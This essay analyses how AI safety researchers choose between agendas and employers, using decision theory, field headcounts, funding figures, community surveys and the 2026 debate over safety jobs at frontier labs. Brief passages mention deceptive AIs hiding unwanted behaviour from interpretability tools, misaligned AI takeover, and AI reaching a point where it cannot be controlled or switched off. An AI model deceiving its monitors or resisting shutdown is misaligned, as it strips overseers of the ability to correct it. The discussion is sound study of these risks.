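Fullhart considers a voter in New Jersey, where *The Economist* gave Joe Biden more than a 99% chance of winning in 2020. Her vote almost certainly won't decide anything, and voting takes a couple of hours. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should probably stay at home. The case for voting is better in a swing state, but even there the chance of one vote deciding the presidency is one in ten million on an optimistic estimate.

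Under EDT, she should also consider what her decision indicates about other people. Voters with backgrounds and opinions like hers tend to make similar decisions, and some of them live in swing states. If she votes, they are more likely to vote too, and her candidate is more likely to win the country. Fullhart concludes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can have a good reason to contribute to a collective effort even when they don't expect to affect the outcome.

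One objection is that she already learns far more from polls than she could from her own vote. Fullhart replies that polls can also show how closely people like her resemble one another, which would make her vote more informative. Another objection is that whatever leads her to vote may also lead her opponents to vote. That is possible, but the two effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence.

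EDT can also give strange advice. It implies that a voter whose candidate always loses should vote for the candidate she thinks is worse. Fullhart accepts this but shows that it can't apply to most people. If one person in a group of ten always does the opposite of the other nine, each of those nine still acts like eight others.

These replies show that a vote can be evidence of how others vote, but Fullhart doesn't estimate how strong the evidence is. A voter who has studied the polls and knows her own leanings may learn almost nothing more from voting.

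Fullhart's argument extends to an agenda with a minimum team size, though Fullhart doesn't discuss careers. Suppose again that agent foundations has ten people and produces nothing until it has 15, at which point it is worth 0.81. A newcomer knows of four others who might join and would otherwise work outside AI safety. She thinks there is a 0.8% chance that all four will join. Under CDT, joining B is worth 0.008 × 0.81 = 0.0065, slightly less than the 0.0078 she would add to A.

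Now suppose the five of them think alike, and if she learned she had joined B, she would raise her estimate of the chance of the other four joining to 1.5%. Under EDT, joining B is then worth 0.012 and is the better choice. A correlation this weak would not have changed her decision if each person's work had been useful alone.

In practice, she should write to the other four. An email could raise the chance of their joining by much more than 0.7 percentage points, and the effect would be causal. EDT is most useful to people who can't find or contact one another.

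### The Evidentialist's Wager

Most decision theorists who take a side prefer CDT. MacAskill and colleagues argue that altruists should usually act on EDT even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct.

The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. One box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and a second box is closed. You can take either the closed box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has put ten doses in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both.

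Under CDT, you should take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and the first box saves one extra life. Under EDT, you should take only the closed box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box save 9.9 lives on average and people who take both save 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives.

Suppose you give EDT 1% credence and CDT 99%. If you weight the stakes under each theory by your credence in it, taking one box scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and taking both scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, which is 11.25 times as high.

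Many other people, now or in the future, may face similar choices and think about them as you do. Under EDT, your choice is evidence that they will choose the same way, so their patients count too. Under CDT, their choices have no bearing on yours, because you can't affect them. If your taking one box raises the probability that each of these people does too by one percentage point, 1,025 of them are enough to raise the stakes under EDT by a factor of 11.25. MacAskill and colleagues think the real number could be far larger, since Earth alone might support 10¹⁶ future lives. The argument works only for altruists, because a selfish person gains nothing from cures that strangers find.

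It also depends on hedging, which means giving some weight to a theory you think is probably wrong when much more is at stake if it's right. To support this, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. You can pay $5 to read it before choosing your boxes. If you ought simply to follow the correct theory, whichever it is, you should never pay, because you could follow that theory without reading the book and save $5. But if lives were at stake, refusing to pay would seem reckless.

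They don't apply the wager to careers either. In the 15-person team example, CDT favours A by 0.0013 and EDT favours B by 0.0044. A newcomer who hedged the same way would join B if her credence in EDT were above about 23%. That threshold is far higher than in the medical example because her choice is evidence about only four other people. If the two theories agree, as they usually do when an agenda is gradually filling up, she doesn't need to hedge.

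### Doubts about the wager

Someone firmly committed to causal decision theory (CDT) will reject the wager's starting point. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can see into both boxes. Almost everyone who takes only one box leaves with a million dollars, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz still thinks it is rational to take both, because you always get $1,000 more than you would have got by taking one. But his argument supports having a high credence in CDT, and the wager is meant for people who already do. To avoid its conclusion, you would need to be almost certain of CDT or refuse to hedge.

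The stakes under two theories also may not be comparable at all. Moral philosophers face the same problem with average and total utilitarianism, which aim to maximize average and total wellbeing respectively. If the two theories value a change equally in a world with one person, then total utilitarianism has a million times as much at stake in a world with a million people, so hedging between them nearly always favors total utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues answer that EDT and CDT differ only in which probabilities they use. Someone who is unsure between them still values each outcome the same way, so a life saved should count equally under both.

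They also show that their hedging method can favour CDT over EDT. In their example, you can take two boxes of money for charity or only the second. The first contains $10,000, and the second contains $20,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and otherwise nothing. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as you do, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. Under CDT, $10,000 is at stake. Under EDT, $9,600 would be at stake without the twin, but he cancels half of that, leaving $4,800. MacAskill and colleagues expect such cases to be rare.

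They are more troubled by a regress. If you are unsure which decision theory is correct, you should presumably also be unsure whether hedging is correct, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. They call this a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. The regress seems a good reason not to let a 1% credence in EDT overrule a strong causal case for a particular job.

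### How alike career decisions are

People in effective altruism seem to make similar choices for similar reasons. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) says they tend to agree about which causes matter most, and to take seriously the possibility that they are wrong when equally informed people disagree with them. Both tendencies would make their career decisions more alike.

People who reason alike also hear the same advice. *The career and the community* (2019) recalls that many people understood the movement's original message to be that it was short of money, and many of them took up earning to give. The next message was that direct work was the most valuable path. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* models how career advisers can sincerely recommend gambles that mostly fail. Each reader may see only one opening and their own decision, even though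 hundreds of others are reading the same advice.

This is good evidence for a forecast, but it doesn't show that a newcomer learns anything more from her own choice. Suppose she knows that a popular post has drawn her and many other readers to B. She can already predict a rush, and she may learn very little more about the others from whether she joins B, because she knows the common cause of their choices. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the idea that a person can feel the urge behind an act before acting on it. It brings EDT's advice closer to CDT's, especially for people who understand their own motives.

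Her choice is also most informative about people who decide the same way. If she tosses a coin because she has thought about EDT, her choice is evidence about other newcomers who have thought about EDT, but provides hardly any evidence about those who have never heard of it. If only five of the other 99 reason as she does, she still has to forecast what the remaining 94 will do.

The most direct application of these ideas to careers comes from a debate about cooperation across very large distances. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that if the universe is large enough, it contains people who reason as we do but have different values. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account too. If that is right, someone choosing a cause should aim for a compromise between her own values and theirs.

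*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Buhler, 2023) tests this on Alice, a young adult who wants to devote her career to preventing suffering on a vast scale. Oesterheld's argument would give her reason to change her plans only if she had counterparts whose decisions are linked to hers but whose values differ, and if she knew roughly what those values are, how common each one is and what she could do to serve them. Buhler accepts the argument in theory but thinks Alice should keep her plans because she can't find out enough about her counterparts' values.

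Buhler also thinks links between decisions are fragile. Alice might react differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who told her about it, so even her decisions before and after lunch might not be linked. If two people do think alike, it is probably because they have similar backgrounds, which would tend to give them similar values too. Buhler later disagreed with parts of the post and recommended DiGiovanni's work as a better case for the same conclusion.

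In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that the idea should guide humans or early AI systems. In DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, people's choices plausibly correlate much more with those of people who share their values than with those of people who don't. If so, Alice's compromise would be evidence of very little compromise by people with different values, so she would get almost nothing in return.

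That objection is weaker in the case of the 100 newcomers. They already want the same thing, so on DiGiovanni's model their choices could be fairly strongly correlated, and none of them has to serve anyone else's values. Buhler's point about fragility matters more here. Two newcomers with identical credences may still choose differently because one liked her interviewer or the other has a partner in another city. Accidents like these weaken the evidential case for acting as if everyone will do the same, and also help people spread out.

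Correlated choices may also affect how much risk a person should accept. Someone might hesitate to work on preventing a catastrophe because one career will almost certainly make no difference. If her decision is linked to many others, she can treat it as evidence about a large effort that is much more likely to matter. But a commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* points out that the results of linked decisions are correlated too. People who think alike tend to make the same mistakes, and if alignment is too hard for one of them, it may be too hard for all of them.

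## How people in AI safety actually choose

The real imbalance between interpretability and agent foundations seems even larger than the hypothetical 90-to-10 split, and most newcomers probably have less choice than the researcher with two offers.

### Where the people and money are

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety work in September 2025, with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. The estimate for 2022 was about 300. Adding up the entries for five kinds of work gives these totals:

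| Kind of work | Full-time staff | Largest employer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40) |
| Evaluations, or tests of what models can and will do | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50) |
| Safety of language models | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| AI control | 11 | Redwood Research (10) |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research (5) |

These figures are rough. The compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. Each organisation has a single category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. About a third of the total falls under "miscellaneous". An academic who commented on the post thought it missed many university researchers who do safety work without calling it that. It may also miss people at AI companies. It lists 90 technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, whereas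 Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the companies' safety staff might fill a transatlantic flight.

Given these headcounts and the researcher's credences of 0.7 and 0.3, one more person in agent foundations is worth 6.5 times as much as one more in interpretability, or 4.4 times as much if we leave out Anthropic.

The 122-to-8 split is consistent with people following the marginal rule, since under logarithmic returns it is the best split for a field that gives agent foundations a credence of about 6%. It could also arise if everyone followed the own-credence rule and about 6% of them preferred agent foundations, or if people took the jobs they could get.

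The list of employers partly supports the last explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the evaluator METR and the interpretability company Goodfire employ 150 of the 222 people in interpretability and evaluations. Much of how the field divides its effort therefore depends on what a few organisations decided to hire for.

Money is harder to divide by agenda. The largest philanthropic funder is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It doesn't break these totals down by agenda, but some of its grants are now large enough to change how funding is split between agendas. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, received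 $160 million, almost as much as the 2024 total. Redwood Research, which employed nearly everyone in the table's row for AI control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

This funding has grown about sixfold in two years, while the number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year. Some of the money will go to computing power and higher salaries. Even so, an extra person has probably become more valuable relative to an extra dollar. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

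### What people in the field say it needs

*Big Picture AI Safety* draws on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own view of the world and not defer to others. The experts were most enthusiastic about interpretability, evaluations and governance research. By September 2025, interpretability and evaluations were the largest specific agendas in the headcount, so people had gone into areas these experts found most promising.

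The interviews left out an important group of dissenters because nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had been the largest employer in agent foundations. According to the headcount, the institute's ten technical posts ended in 2024, cutting the number of people working on agent foundations from 18 to 8, and it had a new advocacy team from the same year.

Two surveys in 2026 included direct questions about the margin. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers in February from 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk. They rated whether the community should put fewer or more resources into each risk "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 to +2. The average rating was +0.78 for the risk of people using AI to seize power, but −0.14 for misaligned AI taking over, the danger the earlier interviewees had mentioned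 most.

They also chose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked first, while technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, with 15% choosing it.

The leaders could give these answers and still think technical research is important. One wrote that all the issues were extremely important and that the ratings reflected which seemed most neglected. This respondent was applying the marginal rule with their own credences. A commenter suspected that respondents read the question differently, with some dividing up a fixed budget and others voting for more of everything. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

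The same commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and then recommended memos that emphasised the risk of human takeover. The organisers replied that many attendees probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The survey is useful evidence of what this group thinks, but the commenter guessed that the group represents only about 30% of thinking on the subject.

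In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh asked forum readers to vote on 15 statements in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. One statement was that work on s-risks (the danger of suffering on a vast scale) is more important at the margin than work on existential risks. They explained in a note that this was about where the next dollar is best spent, not which area matters more overall. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares the readers' votes with those of a panel of 14 researchers. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel's average for the s-risk statement was +1.2 and the readers' was −1.2.

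The polls don't establish that experts see more marginal value in s-risk work. CaML, which ran them, studies how to make AI compassionate towards all sentient beings. A commenter counted about five panel members who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, a far larger proportion than among alignment researchers. A panel chosen differently might well have agreed with the readers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers, but its data are from early 2024.

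People also disagreed about what "neglected" means. When asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, those who said yes tended to compare the attention it gets with the amount of suffering at stake. Those who said no compared that attention with how much the general public cares. So two people can agree on how many people work on a problem and still disagree about whether it is neglected.

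The answers about interpretability are the most relevant to the researcher. Among forum readers, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly split. Those who agreed could still support interpretability work, since it might catch unwanted behaviour in models that aren't trying to hide it. One voter in the CaML polls thought agent foundations was neglected relative to everything else, and said that although it might look intractable, "barely anyone is trying".

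### Deference, clustering and the jobs on offer

Several people have claimed that newcomers let 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving choose for them. 80,000 Hours clearly reaches a large part of the field. According to its *About* page, it has supported more than 1,000 people in moving to work on AI risk, and the field's headcount in September 2025, including policy and advocacy, was about 1,100. The two figures don't cover the same people, and the first doesn't show how many would have moved anyway. 80,000 Hours described its 2025 decision to narrow its focus to AI as "taking a bet", and a mistake in that bet would affect many careers at once.

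The main evidence of Coefficient Giving's influence is its budget. According to a guess in an April 2026 review of hiring in the field, it supplies well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. That gives it great influence over which projects exist, whether or not newcomers trust its judgement. It has less influence over Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body.

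The evidence that newcomers copy prestigious people consists mostly of personal impressions. A 2026 post by people fairly new to the field describes aspiring researchers who want to work at Redwood or Anthropic because those places are popular, and then assume the work there must have the most impact. The writers include themselves in the criticism but don't count how many people do this. A commenter suggested instead that people may not think hard about what is worth doing because funders will decide what they can do anyway.

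Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that research concentrates on a few ideas because researchers and funders live, work and socialise together. It relies mainly on interviews and examples. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for Dovetail, found it much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in interpretability misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The headcount can't confirm his explanation, because it shows that Anthropic pays for 40 interpretability posts but not why the other 82 people chose the field.

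People have long complained that the field is insular and lacks independent thought, and some of the 17 experts interviewed in 2023 and 2024 named these among its mistakes. But people in a close-knit field may have picked up this criticism from one another too, so its frequency is weak evidence that it is true.

There is even less evidence about pay and prestige. Transformer reports that the average computer science doctoral student receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, which is an incentive to leave university. *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* argues that less prestigious work, such as demonstrating AI's dangers to decision-makers, may achieve more at the margin if advanced AI comes soon. Neither source shows how many people choose a job for its pay or prestige when they believe another would do more good.

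There is better data on how hard it is to enter the field. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had about 20 times as many applications in 2025 as three years earlier, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. The April 2026 review reports, based on unpublished research, that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete such fellowships during 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 headcount. Some people complete more than one fellowship and the headcount is too low, but there still seem to be many more trained beginners than posts for them.

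MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. The programme selects people who are already keen and able, so many of them might have found such work without it. They also entered the job market before the latest increase in graduates. The figure doesn't show whether they work on the agenda they would have chosen.

For most newcomers, the offers they receive probably matter more than either rule. Established researchers, employers and funders have more freedom, and their choices determine which jobs everyone else can apply for. Coefficient Giving says it aims to make progress on the most important and neglected problems, which is close to applying the marginal rule with its own credences. If a newcomer's only offer is from an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, and she accepts it, she is in effect acting on the funder's credences, even if she has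 never deferred to anyone.

Researchers could test this by surveying people before they start applying for positions, asking which agenda they think is most promising and where they think one more person would add the most. They could then record which offers each person receives and accepts.

### The appeal to spend 2027 on AI safety

On 30 November 2026, 80,000 Hours published an appeal by Luisa Rodriguez, one of its podcast hosts. She asks anyone who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. Her appeal extends to people who now work on global health or animal welfare, and she says it is painful to ask them to stop. She thinks that within 12 to 18 months AI could pass a point of no return, after which nobody could control or switch off the most capable systems. If so, 2027 might be the last year most people could make a difference.

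Rodriguez takes her priorities from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving. Zabel thinks most people should try to influence AI companies, work on policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours and also funds some of the groups she recommends. Her view and Zabel's therefore don't count as two independent opinions.

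Zabel also estimates how much useful time people lose by waiting to change jobs. Someone who has a year left to make a difference and needs three months to change jobs has nine useful months, so waiting one month loses 11% of them. With two years left, the same delay loses less than 5%. The urgency therefore depends heavily on how likely the reader thinks a very early deadline is.

Rodriguez says there is no longer much uncertainty about the most important thing to work on. That is a claim about overall importance, and it wouldn't by itself show that an extra person adds much. Her claim about marginal value is that most of the work is "badly understaffed", that organisations can't find the right people, and that funding is available for good projects. If she is right, replaceability hardly matters for a suitable person who joins.

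This can be true even with acceptance rates below 3% if organisations are short of experienced people but have plenty of beginners. According to the April 2026 review, hiring managers look for people who need little supervision because they have too few senior staff to provide it. Some fellowships took fewer people than they had room for. A public appeal probably increases the number of applicants much more than the number who meet this standard.

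So the marginal value of answering the appeal could be very high for an experienced manager and close to zero for the thousandth applicant to a junior research post. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* recommends looking for the AI safety version of one's current job, in fields such as operations, journalism or government. That is advice to choose by fit, and it should spread people across roles more than a general call to join would.

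The appeal could also make some work more crowded. Rodriguez names METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute for testing how dangerous models are, and those three employed all 100 people listed under evaluations in the 2025 headcount. She doesn't mention agent foundations. That makes sense if only a year remains, because new theory would probably take too long to be useful, but her list may not suit a reader who expects to have ten years.

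### The odds of a mid-career move

A 2025 model estimates the cost of moving into AI safety for Alice, a hypothetical senior software engineer in her thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. Leaving her job for six months to look for one in AI safety would cost her $25,000. If she found one, she would lose $78,000 a year in lower pay and forgone donations.

To compare this with the good she would do, the model expresses everything in dollars. Suppose Alice would consider her new work as good as a donation of $100,000 a year. Her net gain from getting the job is then $22,000 a year. If she expects the work to matter for three years, success is worth $66,000. Suppose also that two suitable jobs come up each month. She breaks even when

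2 × (chance of success per application) × $66,000 = monthly cost of searching

Searching costs her about $4,200 a month, so she needs a 3.2% chance per application. Over 12 applications, that gives her a 32% chance of getting a job. Trying can therefore be reasonable even though she will probably fail.

The table shows how the answer changes with her assumptions.

| Value of Alice's work | Chance she needs per application | Chance of a job in six months at that rate |
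|---|---|---|
| $100,000 a year for three years | 3.2% | 32% |
| $100,000 a year for one year | 9.5% | 70% |
| $200,000 a year for one year | 1.7% | 19% |
| $100,000 a year, but the next candidate would have done work worth $30,000 | Not worth it at any odds | – |

If Alice thinks only a year remains, she has less time to recover the cost of moving, so she needs better odds. Rodriguez's case for haste works only if the work is also much more valuable in that year. In the last row, Alice adds only $70,000 a year beyond what would have happened without her, less than the $78,000 she gives up.

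How much Alice adds over the next candidate depends on how much applicants differ. If they are fairly similar, a larger pool improves the runner-up about as much as the person hired, so the gap between them doesn't grow. In that version of the model, the move isn't worthwhile for her. If a few applicants are far better than the rest, the gap grows with the pool. Being hired from a large pool then suggests that she is one of those few, and trying can be worth the lost pay.

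The same uncertainty affects what advisers should recommend. An extra applicant may be better than everyone else, which benefits the field. But when applicants fail, they lose their savings and the charities they support lose donations, while advisers and employers lose almost nothing. An organisation that judges itself by the number of people it persuades to apply can therefore encourage too many. In one version of the model, where ability varies enormously, the best number of applicants is about 30,000, but more than 400,000 would find it worth trying. When applicants have similar ability, however, too few try.

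Those totals are far too large to use as forecasts for such a small field, but they do show that the answer depends on how ability is distributed. The model includes no data on that, and the nearest evidence comes from universities. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimate that within narrow fields, an American professor at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about 29 times as much from the same resources as one at the 10th. They treat this figure as an upper bound. It reflects professors' beliefs about themselves, because it is inferred from how much salary they say they would give up for research funding or fewer administrative duties. If applicants to AI safety vary even roughly as much, there is a good case for encouraging many people to try, provided that employers can recognise the best ones.

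The model is optimistic in some ways. It treats each application as a separate chance, although an employer's reason for rejecting Alice will often apply elsewhere too. It also assumes that she can return to her old job. But it leaves out anything useful she learns while searching.

Its most practical advice is to apply for a few jobs, or for a grant to cover the move, before resigning. If Alice is rejected, she still has her job and has learned something about her chances. Rodriguez also recommends starting small, with one application or one evening of reading, so the model and the appeal lead to similar advice. Advisers could help by publishing how many people with a background like hers apply and how many succeed.

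### What it costs to change direction

Alice is changing fields, but researchers who stay in the same field also find it hard to change topics. The best measurements come from American medical research. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, offered grants for particular topics. The data cover 2002 to 2009, according to ACSH, an American science-advocacy group. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to a grant's topic, then estimated how much more money it took to attract scientists whose work was less similar.

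Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early version of Myers's paper, which estimates that shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation requires four times the usual funding, or about $1 million more a year. Myers considers a move of that size small. A move from interpretability to agent foundations would probably be much larger, since it requires different mathematics and mostly different tools.

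Redirecting scientists may still be worth the extra money, because Myers also found that grants for topics the funder chose attracted more productive scientists. The amount needed to persuade a scientist to switch also reflects more than the effort of learning a new subject. The head of a laboratory has equipment, staff and a reputation tied to the old topic, and may like it better.

New graduates have much less to give up than established researchers when they join a neglected agenda. In a field where established researchers rarely move, the balance between agendas therefore has to be corrected mainly through newcomers. If an extra $1 million a year changes an established scientist's direction only slightly, higher salaries may not do much to move senior researchers between agendas, though they could still have a large effect on someone choosing a first job.

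Funders rarely pay scientists just to change what they work on. Myers (2019), in *Scientist-led or mission-oriented*, knew of no grant from a major science funder whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Funders almost always expected new results. AI safety is a partial exception, because some of its funders offer grants for changing careers. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It decided 12 days after the first conversation.

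This kind of support brings people into the field. Someone already working in interpretability who decides she would be more useful in agent foundations may not qualify for it. She might have to spend months learning the subject at her own expense, and only a handful of employers might hire her afterward.

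## A disputed case: safety jobs at the companies building the most advanced AI

Suppose the researcher gets a third offer, a safety job at one of the companies building the most advanced AI. She believes these companies should slow down and doubts that they should exist in their present form. In 2026, people who shared her fears disagreed sharply about whether to take such jobs or stay in them.

She makes a rough estimate. In this job she would do 10 units of good by making AI safer, and 12 units of harm by helping the company build more powerful AI sooner. If she declines, the company will hire somebody less careful, who would do only 6 units of good and the same 12 units of harm. She also has an offer from an independent evaluator, which tests the companies' models from outside. There she would add 3 units.

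Under the own-credence rule, she joins the evaluator because she thinks the company's job does 2 units of harm on balance. Under the marginal rule, she compares herself with her replacement. The job would do 2 units of harm if she took it and 6 if her replacement did, so she would add 4 units of value by taking it, more than the 3 she would add at the evaluator. She therefore takes the company's job, even though she would rather nobody did it.

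### The case for accepting

If a company will build its systems whatever a safety researcher does, she can change only who does the safety work. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes many safety researchers as feeling trapped by this, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

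The argument works only if the company would find a replacement and the replacement would do the job worse. Let q be the chance that the company would otherwise fill the post. Then

value of taking the job = −2 + 6q

If the post would otherwise stay empty, she does 2 units of harm by taking it. She breaks even when q is one third, and the post is better than the evaluator's job only when q is above 83%. A harmful job is more worth taking if someone else would otherwise do it, whereas a good job is usually less worth taking in that case.

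She would also see things that few outsiders can. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, wants safety-minded staff to leave, but concedes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that they have far more information and resources than the public. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wants people inside the companies to help outsiders gather evidence of risk and prepare the technical basis for a pause. Outsiders need access and staff time for this, which someone inside has to provide. Insiders can also press their company to give safety research more computing power.

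### The case against

Her estimate leaves out what the company gains from being able to say she works there. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September 2026 drew worldwide attention, had joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. But he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and so helped make the company's models more capable. If safety staff give a company a reputation that attracts people like Coxon, they help it build more capable models faster, even when their own research doesn't.

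Suppose her joining does another 2 units of harm in this way, because she is a known critic of the companies, and an unknown replacement would have no such effect. She then adds 2 units instead of 4, and the evaluator's job is better.

Anthropic has faced a similar suspicion about its outside advisers. According to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), the company asked religious thinkers to discuss the morals of its models but wouldn't say how their views affected its decisions. One of them wondered whether the company just wanted a religious endorsement.

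Safety research can speed up development more directly, because a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product and the company can release it sooner. Bengio thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

The company might also have paid someone else to do the same work. If her replacement would do all 10 units of good, the job does 2 units of harm whoever holds it, and she adds nothing by taking it. So "somebody else will do it" is a reason to accept the job if that person would do it worse, but a reason to work elsewhere if that person would do it equally well.

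### Who has left and who has stayed

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's resignation post, in which he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought that staff at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, and that staff at Anthropic had but were racing to be first because they trusted no rival to be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible, which means they are following the marginal rule.

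Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. In the longer version of his statement, which Antonin quotes, he says he believes Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person. Anthropic's trying its best would support the marginal case for staying if rivals would try less hard, but it isn't enough to justify staying, because a company can do its best and still cause harm. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

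Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. He called for slower development of the most advanced models and promised to bring in outside evaluators. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, endorsed the plan.

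David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He criticised the company for releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared, and wanted it to plan more like the nuclear industry. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company was expanding its work with external evaluators.

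In an appeal published on 8 October, Bengio says he isn't judging people who stay, but asks them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. He also wants to recruit them. The year before, he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it and similar groups lack time and people. He therefore has a stake in their decision, though this doesn't make his argument wrong. The people who stay have a stake too, as many own shares in their employers. Coxon, by contrast, left two months before he would have received his shares.

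On 22 October, 80,000 Hours published Rob Wiblin's advice to AI company staff. The advice was to reassess whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems) or to stop it going disastrously wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't. This is less demanding than Bengio's appeal, because staff could follow it by changing teams. It also involves comparing opportunities, as the marginal rule does, whereas Bengio first asks whether staff should be part of the enterprise at all.

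Two weeks later, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin asked staff to object loudly to bad decisions and sometimes to quit and speak publicly.

80,000 Hours had approached 22 people with an earlier version of the question, about jobs that make AI more capable, and published 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*. One expert thought the harm of speeding up AI completely outweighed benefits such as influencing colleagues. Another thought companies already had such strong incentives to make progress that a few more people would hardly matter. A third tentatively favoured taking a very senior job to lobby for safety, but not a junior one. Several of the experts counted the skills a newcomer would learn as a benefit. That benefit shrinks if, as Jurkovic expects, AI greatly speeds up AI research in 2027, because the newcomer would have little time to use those skills elsewhere.

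### The argument from policy

Some people think the researcher should act as she would want everyone with her beliefs to act, rather than compare herself with whoever would replace her. If everyone with her beliefs refused to work for these companies, the companies might have to slow down.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposes a strong version of this view that he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, includes Alexander's definition. Under SURA, worried employees should quit even if they do alignment research and think their company is better than its rivals. Worried companies and countries should also stop, even if they expect others to keep racing.

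Suppose 100 people who share the researcher's beliefs hold safety jobs like the one on offer. Each does 2 units of net harm, and each replacement would do 6. If at least 40 of them resign publicly, the alarm forces the company to slow down, which is worth 600 units. The table leaves out any good they do in their next jobs.

| Who resigns | People who stay | Replacements | Slowdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
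| Nobody | −200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| One person | −198 | −6 | 0 | −204 |
| 40 people | −120 | −240 | +600 | +240 |
| Everyone | 0 | −600 | +600 | 0 |

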